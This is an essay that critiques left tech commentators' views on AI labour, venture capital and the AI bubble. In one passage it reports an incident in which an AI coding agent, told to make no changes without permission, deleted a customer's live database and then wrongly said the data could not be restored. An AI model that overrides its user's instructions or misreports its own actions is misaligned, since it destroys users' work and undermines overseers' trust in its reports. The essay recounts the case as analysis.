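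The essay lists modern cases. Critics accused SpinVox, which turned voicemails into text, of using human transcribers. Facebook's personal assistant, M, relied on people until the company closed it in 2018. Some apps that promised to plan a trip from a customer's emails had employees reading the emails. Sadowski gives two motives for hiding the workers, profit and power. A start-up that admits it runs on clerks will struggle to raise money. The Chinese police benefited from a belief that cameras and software could recognise every jaywalker, because the belief deters people whether or not it is true. According to *The New York Times*, teams of people were still sorting through much of the material by hand.

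Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small tasks for people to do online, fits less well. Amazon named it after the hoax, and Sadowski concedes that the company is open about the human workers. His complaint is about pay and dignity, and it is a serious one. He objects to an interface that lets employers command people as if they were operating a machine, for a median wage that one study put at about $2 an hour.

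The hosts tend to treat fake automation and hidden labour as the same thing. Show notes for their episode on the subject, on Play Podcasts, use "Potemkin AI", "fauxtomation" and "ghost work" as names for a single concept. But there is a big difference between fake automation, where a person secretly does the job that a customer thinks software is doing, and hidden labour, where software does the job after people have labelled its training pictures and checked its answers. Exposing fake automation shows that a product doesn't work, while exposing hidden labour shows that somebody may have been badly paid for making it work.

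The 2025 book covers both. Enej Zorman (2025), who reviewed it for the Slovenian journal *Teorija in praksa*, highlights data annotation and content moderation, which companies typically outsource to the Global South. Crane retells a case in which a company employs a team to train a chatbot to imitate them. The chatbot goes wrong, and the staff then have to imitate the chatbot.

The claim about fake automation has held up poorly. In 2018 Sadowski wrote that even dull clickwork was too advanced for "smart" machines. Software now transcribes voicemails, tags pictures and plans trips without hidden human workers. He allowed for this in the same essay, calling Potemkin AI a placeholder that gave the real technology time to arrive, as it now has for these tasks.

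AI systems can also do long and difficult work alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released its predictions for about 200 million proteins. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so hidden workers could not have produced these predictions.

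The claim about hidden labour is more convincing. People still produce and check data for AI systems and moderate what appears online. In work summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), David Nemer and André Sobral say that this labour "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". That is too strong as a general description. The biologists whose laboratory results DeepMind used to train AlphaFold contributed to its predictions, but so did the miners who dug the copper in its computers. Every machine depends on earlier work, which is why Marx called machinery dead labour, but he still accepted that the power loom automated weaving.

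It would be more useful to ask how much human work each system needs per hour of operation. If one remote employee helped a single driverless car all day, that employee would be its driver, but if the same employee helped forty cars, most of the drivers' work would be gone. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) discusses the human labour behind Waymo's cars with the sociologist Alex Hanna, but the existence of that labour doesn't show which of these cases applies to Waymo.

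Crane argues on practical grounds that the humans will stay, because even the most advanced models can't be relied on without some human input. Sadowski's joke about "Habsburg AI", named after the inbred dynasty, also implies a need for humans, since it suggests that models trained on other models' output will degenerate. Both may be right about particular systems, but their claims depend on how good the technology is, and improvements can overturn them. So far the models have got much better, even with more machine-made text in circulation.

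Forelle's other main criticism is that Sadowski generalises broadly and rarely looks at how a technology works out in a particular place. This matters for hidden labour because an annotator's bargaining power depends on local wages, labour law and the other jobs available, which vary widely across "the Global South". Forelle adds that Sadowski underuses feminist and decolonial studies of technology, which could have shown more of the sexism and imperialism involved.

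### AI as an overseer

Ongweso is more concerned with how employers use AI to watch and control workers than with whether it can replace them. He develops this idea in essays such as *AI, slavery, surveillance, and capitalism*. On Newsletterly's page for *The Tech Bubble*, he describes the series as covering AI's "historical origins as a tool for social control and labor discipline".

The history goes back to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. He also wrote *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, a book about dividing and supervising work, published a year before Britain moved to abolish slavery in the West Indies. An essay in the magazine Logic traces his methods to the plantation, where owners had already worked out how to split tasks, watch workers and measure output. Garrison Lovely similarly argues in Jacobin's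 *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) that the first computers were designed with labour discipline in mind.

Babbage also wanted his Difference Engine to produce mathematical tables without the mistakes that human calculators made. Even if his only purpose had been to control workers, that wouldn't show what a hospital is doing with a language model today. The origin of a machine is a reason to look for a certain use, but someone still has to check whether the machine is used that way.

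Ongweso's newsletter essay *Uber's Bastards II* (2025) discusses a report by Katie Wells and three colleagues for Fairwork US on companies that manage workers by algorithm. At these companies, software can offer jobs, set pay and drop workers whose ratings fall, with no supervisor for them to argue with. Merchant sees a similar pattern in offices. He writes that AI has arrived, but instead of replacing tens of millions of workers "it's mostly making them miserable".

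This is the strongest of the hosts' claims about AI and labour, because it doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A crude program can time a warehouse worker's breaks, and a very good one can read every email in the company. An employer can also hold down wages by threatening to replace workers, before replacing any of them. But the claim covers only some uses of AI. A self-employed translator who drafts with AI has no boss to discipline her, though her clients may start offering less.

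The subtitle of Tarnoff's *The Labor Theory of AI* (2025) describes AI as perhaps the first attempt to automate and discipline labour "that even its creators don't fully comprehend". AI is less useful for overseeing workers if the owner can't tell why it does what it does.

### Are the jobs going?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since generative AI came into wide use. But *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), by the Budget Lab at Yale, found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the nearly three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

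Both can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The Yale study found that the mix of occupations was already shifting in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of the change. The Stanford economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but that would not remove the effect of, say, a glut of young programmers. A relative decline can also happen without a fall in employment. If employment in exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while employment in the others grew from 100 to 115, the relative decline would be about 13 per cent, even if nobody had been fired. Jacobin does report a fall of 16 per cent in just over a year, citing Stanford's work on payroll data.

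The prospects of young Americans in exposed jobs have probably suffered, but how much of this is due to AI is uncertain. If AI is responsible, the hosts are right that employers use it against labour, and the idea of AI as a façade becomes harder to defend. It could still be defended, since a manager who believes the advertising can stop hiring before the software works. Neither study describes anything like an economy without workers. At most, they describe firms in the middle row of the table, which save on wages while other people's labour still sets the price.

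### Silicon Valley as the existential risk

A machine that could do everything people do might also pose dangers unrelated to wages. In May 2023, more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Ongweso responded on 7 June in *The Nation* with *AI Doesn't Pose an Existential Risk—but Silicon Valley Does*, which compared the signatories to the coalition that invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

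He regards the warning as marketing, an idea he takes from Merchant. It makes the product sound powerful and distracts from current harms, such as surveillance and the theft of art. His best evidence is the behaviour of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed the statement. Altman had threatened to pull the company out of the European Union over its planned regulation, while proposing rules that would have limited AI development to firms with enough resources for safety work.

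Ongweso then gives three reasons for calling the industry itself a "societal-scale risk". First, it grew out of several antidemocratic lines of thought. Second, its search for profit makes this worse, because companies finance tools for surveillance, deportation and killing, and the public has almost no chance to object. Third, regulation alone can't remove these traits, which he traces to computing's origins in managing plantations and crushing workers' revolts.

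The last of these is again an argument from origins, and it fits poorly with Sadowski's praise for Lina Khan, who used existing regulation to make companies destroy algorithms. The first two are serious charges, but all three are about the industry, and none shows that AI is safe. Ongweso's only argument for its safety is the motives of the people giving the warning. Altman's were certainly mixed, but academics signed the warning too, and someone selling a product can still tell the truth about it. The two sides also use "existential" differently. The signatories meant the death of everyone, while Ongweso means a world of violent borders and permanent surveillance, which people would survive.

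Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article on labour discipline, also takes the danger from AI seriously. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin* he points out that corporations are already good at continuing to do risky things that others want them to stop. An AI model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would be very reluctant to switch it off. On this view, Ongweso's premises strengthen the case for worrying about AI, because a company that ignores the public and leaves others to deal with the consequences of its mistakes is a bad one to put in charge of a dangerous machine.

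Some sceptics rely on better arguments than motive. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport says that nobody knows how to build a system far more capable than people, and that the leading companies are many innovations away from one. The first point is a fair challenge to anyone who gives a date, but the second is partly a guess, because nobody knows how many innovations are missing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but would deal with more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. That is a reasonable position about priorities, and Ongweso could have taken it without denying the danger.

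An accident in July 2025 is more directly relevant to the dispute. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised.

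Ongweso could rightly reply that a company built the agent, sold it and let it reach a live database, and that this harmed a customer. A deleted database is also nowhere near as serious as extinction. But nobody at Replit wanted the agent to destroy a customer's data, for profit or otherwise. A public laboratory could have made the same mistake with the same models. Taking AI away from Silicon Valley would change who is responsible for such an accident, and might make people more careful, but the models would still need fixing.

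## Venture capital, the AI bubble and Silicon Valley's ideology

Venture capitalists hold much of the power that the hosts want to take from Silicon Valley. Their funds invest in young companies and expect a few very large successes to pay for many failures. A new company has no sales record to show a bank, so it sells part of itself to a fund instead of borrowing. Ongweso described the arrangement in *Abolish Venture Capital*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. Most of a fund's money comes from outside investors, including rich individuals, companies, universities and the pension schemes of teachers and firefighters. The fund's managers charge them a yearly fee and keep a share of any profit.

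### How a fund pays its managers

Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that charges 2 per cent a year for ten years. The managers collect $20 million in fees whatever the results, though many real funds charge less in their later years. The managers invest the other $80 million in twenty start-ups, at $4 million each. Once the investors have their $100 million back, the managers also keep 20 per cent of the profit, a typical share.

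The managers could pick twenty dependable firms that will each grow in value by half, or twenty risky ones that each have a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth a hundred times what the fund paid and will otherwise be worth nothing.

| What happens | Fund ends with | Managers' fees | Managers' share of profit | Investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the dependable firms grow by half | $120m | $20m | $4m | $116m |
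| One of the twenty gambles succeeds | $400m | $20m | $60m | $340m |
| None of the gambles succeeds | $0 | $20m | $0 | $0 |

There is about a 36 per cent chance that every gamble fails. The managers would still prefer the gambles, because a single success earns them fifteen times the profit share that the dependable firms would, and if every gamble fails they only miss out on $4 million they might have earned. The investors may well agree, without anyone being dishonest, since the gambles return far more on average. A company can become worth a hundred times its starting price only by growing very fast in a very large market, so the fund has little use for a good business that serves one city. Ongweso says investors really want a start-up to become a monopoly, which would let it dictate prices and working conditions.

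The arrangement also rewards grand promises. Start-ups raise money in rounds, and each round sets a new price for the whole company. If the fund paid $4 million for a tenth of a start-up and later investors value the company at $400 million, the fund's stake is worth $40 million on paper, though nobody has received any cash. Managers usually start raising their next fund long before the first has finished, and a paper gain helps them attract investors. The founders want a high valuation too. Early investors can sell their shares once the company is on the stock market, whether or not it ever makes a profit.

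### The case for abolition

Ongweso's *Abolish Venture Capitalism* appeared in *The Nation* in May 2023, two months after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, where most of the region's start-ups kept their money. The bank had bought bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. Investors told their companies to withdraw their deposits, which set off a bank run. Some of those investors then demanded that the government guarantee every deposit, and it did. Ongweso concludes that these supposed risk-takers misjudge risk and leave other people to deal with the results. He adds that the Federal Reserve affirmed his analysis, which is only partly right, because its review criticised looser regulation but blamed the bank's managers first.

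More broadly, he charges that venture capitalists follow one another from one investment fashion to the next and mostly back people they already know. He thinks they favour surveillance and cheap labour because these pay sooner than, for example, a better electricity grid. In the chapter on innovation in his 2025 book, Sadowski makes the political argument that a small wealthy class decides what counts as innovation and answers to nobody when it fails. He told Hendrix that technology isn't held to even the minimal accountability that people demand from other forms of power.

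"Nobody" is too strong, because a pension scheme can refuse to invest in a manager's next fund. But people who live with a product have no such choice, and the contrast with public money is real. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt two years later. The loan became a national scandal, but hardly anyone remembers that private investors lost about a billion dollars on the same company.

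Defenders of venture capital reply that it pays for risky work that banks and governments avoid. Farhad Manjoo, answering an earlier article by Ongweso in *The New York Times*, suggested that Silicon Valley might be the worst way to fund inventions except for all the others, and credited it with the tools that let people work from home during the pandemic. Ongweso doesn't really deny such benefits, but he calls them "ancillary" to the spread of technology for extracting, watching and exploiting.

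The vaccine maker Moderna is a difficult case for both sides. A venture firm, Flagship Pioneering, founded it in 2010, and it had no product on the market until its Covid vaccine in December 2020. Ongweso says venture investors won't take on long pharmaceutical projects like this. Moderna's investors could wait partly because the company joined the stock market in 2018, which let them sell their shares before it had a product on the market. But the Pentagon's research agency had also funded Moderna's early work, so the government shared the risk.

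Ongweso also called app-based labour platforms "unworkable" in the same year that Uber made its first annual operating profit. He could still object that this profit comes at the expense of drivers' earnings, but that would not make the business unworkable.

He is much vaguer about what should replace venture capital. He grants that reforms would do a lot to restrain investors, but says they are not enough and calls for a struggle for power over "the entire system of technological development". Sadowski's proposals for data suggest that public institutions would make more of the investment decisions. They would still have to pick among the twenty start-ups and withstand the criticism when most of them failed. Public investors can do this, though. The department behind the Solyndra loan also lent Tesla $465 million, which the company repaid early.

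Other critics would stop short of abolition. Dash (2026), in *cancer capital*, writes as a founder who has sat in boardrooms with these investors, and thinks bad actors have warped something that used to support innovation. Catherine Bracy, who wrote *World Eaters*, goes further and tells Adam, in *'Venture capital is killing more value than it creates'*, that the harm now outweighs the good. The fund in the table gives some support to the view that bad people are not the main problem. Even if the managers gave up their fees, they would still prefer the gambles, so a dependable firm would need money from somebody with different aims.

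### The Silicon Valley Consensus

Ongweso has written a series of newsletter essays on AI, including one in March 2025 on the overbuilding of AI infrastructure and its energy supply. He calls both the coalition behind this overbuilding and its shared programme the Silicon Valley Consensus. *The Silicon Valley Consensus & the "AI Economy"* (8 September 2025) lists the coalition's members as hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres), venture capitalists, fossil fuel firms, conservatives and reactionaries. Ongweso says they are in a "frenzy of overbuilding, overvaluing, and overinvesting", and that the AI economy has less to do with productivity than with establishing a new political and economic order.

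Most of them gain in fairly obvious ways. Hyperscalers get more computing to rent out, venture capitalists get higher valuations, and gas companies get customers. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Strange bedfellows* notes that Canada's government counts new markets for Canadian gas as a public benefit of data centres. It also says that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association that includes Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google, has joined the fossil fuel industry in lobbying for faster permits and looser rules. Conservatives in government want national power.

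A second lobbying group resembles Ongweso's list even more closely. Google, Meta and Microsoft launched the AI Infrastructure Coalition in the autumn of 2025 to counter public opposition to data centres, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *One Affordability Battle After Another*. The campaign group Moms Clean Air Force names the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as another founding member, and quotes the coalition's co-chair, the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, saying it works "hand in glove" with the Trump administration. So the alliance exists, at least for lobbying, but its members may not agree about much else, and the hyperscalers compete fiercely with one another.

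Most members profit from construction before anyone knows whether customers will pay for the computing, which is the reason to expect overbuilding. A turbine maker is paid when it delivers a turbine, and the fund managers likewise get their fee before demand is known. This reasoning is weakest for the hyperscalers, which fund a large part of the construction and would lose their own money on empty data centres. They might still build too much if each fears falling behind more than wasting money. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* describes technology firms spending unprecedented sums to keep their lead while also asking the government for funds and favourable rules.

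The hyperscalers' role also limits what abolishing venture capital could achieve. Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of their advertising and software profits, so construction would continue without venture capital.

Ongweso's last essay of 2025, *The AI Bubble in 2026 (1/4)*, suggests why the government might keep the AI build-out going. He complains that commentators look only at share prices and spending, and miss the geopolitics. Since the 1970s, oil exporters have sold their oil for dollars and put much of the money into US government bonds, an arrangement called the petrodollar. Ongweso expected to see advocates for a "Compute-Dollar", in which other countries' dependence on American computing would serve a similar purpose. He takes the history from Evgeny Morozov, who starts it with Theodore Roosevelt gaining control of customs collection in the Dominican Republic. By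 1912 an American bank also controlled customs collection in Nicaragua, and US marines then occupied the country for 21 years.

If Washington sees data centres this way, it might support more of them than paying customers need. But the comparison with oil is loose, because an oil importer has to keep buying oil, while a country that dislikes America's terms can run a free Chinese AI model on chips it already has until they wear out.

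### What kind of bubble?

People who call AI a bubble may mean that companies are building more computing than customers will pay for, that investors are paying more for shares than future profits will justify, or that the technology is useless. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* advises readers to "think railroads, not crypto". Many investors in Britain's railways lost their money in the 1840s because companies had built too much and the shares were too expensive, but passengers kept using the trains.

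In January 2025, Sadowski said that supply drives AI, not demand. The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are a good test of this because the company gets most of its money from customers who pay for AI. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, published in *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion it took in during the same months of 2025. Sadowski's statement is therefore wrong as a description of AI now, and so is the claim that the technology is useless.

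The criticism was more reasonable when he made it, but it was weak even then. Hardly anybody was asking for a telephone before telephones existed, and people may still want a product even if the idea came from its makers.

Anthropic's costs are also awkward for Ongweso, because companies don't usually pay extra for something that is in oversupply. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had too little computing. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It booked $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations, but it mainly blamed the loss on computing that it had bought at short notice, which cost much more than computing under long contracts.

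Sceptics reply that some of the demand is circular. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble* points out that Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic, and may add $30 billion, while Amazon put in another $5 billion. Anthropic will spend much of this on renting computers from hyperscalers. This is a good reason to distrust the hyperscalers' cloud sales as a measure of demand. It does less damage to Anthropic's $17 billion, which is revenue from customers and doesn't include the investments. (Some of those customers are start-ups spending venture capital, and the total doesn't reveal how many.)

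The first claim could still prove true in the years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It can pay only if it keeps growing, and growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million.

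The slowdown may have been sharper than that. Before the official figures came out, Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from press reports that monthly revenue had barely risen between July and September. Quarterly revenue could still have risen sharply. To illustrate with invented monthly figures that add up to Blodget's quarterly totals, suppose revenue was $2.6 billion in April, $3.8 billion in May and $5.2 billion in June, then $5.5 billion, $5.6 billion and $5.7 billion in the next three months. The quarterly total would have risen by 45 per cent even though growth had nearly stopped by July. A shortage of computing capacity could produce the same pattern by limiting how much the company could sell.

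For the industry as a whole, the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a Bain & Company estimate that data center construction will pay for itself only if AI brings in $2 trillion a year by 2030. Anthropic's revenue is currently running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic is one of several sellers and has been growing very quickly, so the target isn't absurd, but it is a long way off. Thompson's (2026) *'Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question'* said in March that the evidence for a bubble had become both much stronger and much weaker, which still seems right. At the time, forecasts put private spending on AI in 2026 at more than $700 billion.

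Whether share prices exceed value is just as uncertain. Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. These results show that investors wanted the shares, but not that the shares were worth their price.

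A rough calculation shows how much growth they are betting on. If a fair price for a mature company is 25 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. Its operating margin in the third quarter was 15 per cent, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges. At that margin it would need revenue of $400 billion a year, about six times its current pace. A company that has just grown twelvefold could reach that, but only if it keeps growing.

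None of this would satisfy a Luddite, because a product can make money without doing its customers good, as casinos do. But the hosts would have to argue that on its merits, without relying on a crash.

### Selling the inevitable

Sadowski's 2025 book also has a chapter on how companies sell a particular future as inevitable so that people act as if it had arrived. Suppose a software company announces that every accountant will soon work through AI. A manager who believes this stops hiring trainees, a college closes its bookkeeping course, and a power company orders gas turbines for the data centres. Five years later there are few young accountants and many new gas plants, and going back would be expensive, though the software company never had to persuade anyone that this future was a good one.

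This is the most useful part of the hosts' account of ideology because it explains why the Luddite's question of whether a machine should exist so often sounds naive. The question seems pointless to anyone who assumes the machine is coming anyway.

The method doesn't always work, though. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because its founder was sure that people would soon spend their time in virtual worlds, but most people stayed away. Ongweso himself uses the metaverse as an example of failure. AI was promoted in the same way and did far better, which suggests that the product mattered more than the pitch. A forecast can also be right even if it helps the seller. Anyone who in January 2025 dismissed predictions of rapid AI progress as marketing would have been badly prepared for 2026.

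Andreessen Horowitz also appeals to patriotism. "American Dynamism", the subject of an episode of This Machine Kills, is the firm's name for investing in companies that it thinks serve the national interest, in fields such as defence, aerospace and manufacturing. The appeal to patriotism makes these technologies harder to refuse, because objecting to a weapon or a surveillance system can look like helping China. In *The Nation*, Ongweso had described a similar "techno-nationalism" in calls for a new cold war by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alex Karp of the military software company Palantir. He noted that Silicon Valley was still eager to make money in China. That is a fair reason to doubt the patriotism, but a country may need better drones even if their sellers mainly want money.

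Sadowski thinks the industry's move to the right around Donald Trump's second election revealed beliefs its leaders had long held. The rival explanation is that firms adapted to whoever was in power. Ongweso's essay gives Sadowski's view some support, since Ongweso was already complaining about reactionary libertarians among the investors in May 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Paris Marx, who hosts Tech Won't Save Us, suggested a third explanation that year, that investors who saw themselves as benefactors reacted badly to criticism and moved right partly because of it.

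The timing helps to separate these explanations. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July 2024, four months before the election, so they were not adapting to a president in office. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund after he had won, which looks much more like adaptation. Most of the money also came from one donor rather than the wider industry. Moms Clean Air Force puts technology leaders' support for Trump at $273 million, of which Elon Musk gave more than $240 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $2.5 million each.

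Andreessen had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, which is hard to explain if he was always on the right. A dislike of regulation could explain both choices, if he thought Democrats would leave his companies alone in 2016 and no longer thought so in 2024. That belief would be old, as Sadowski says, but it could lead him to support either party. If a Democratic president offered the same military contracts and equally light rules, Andreessen's response would show how much of his other support for the right came from conviction.
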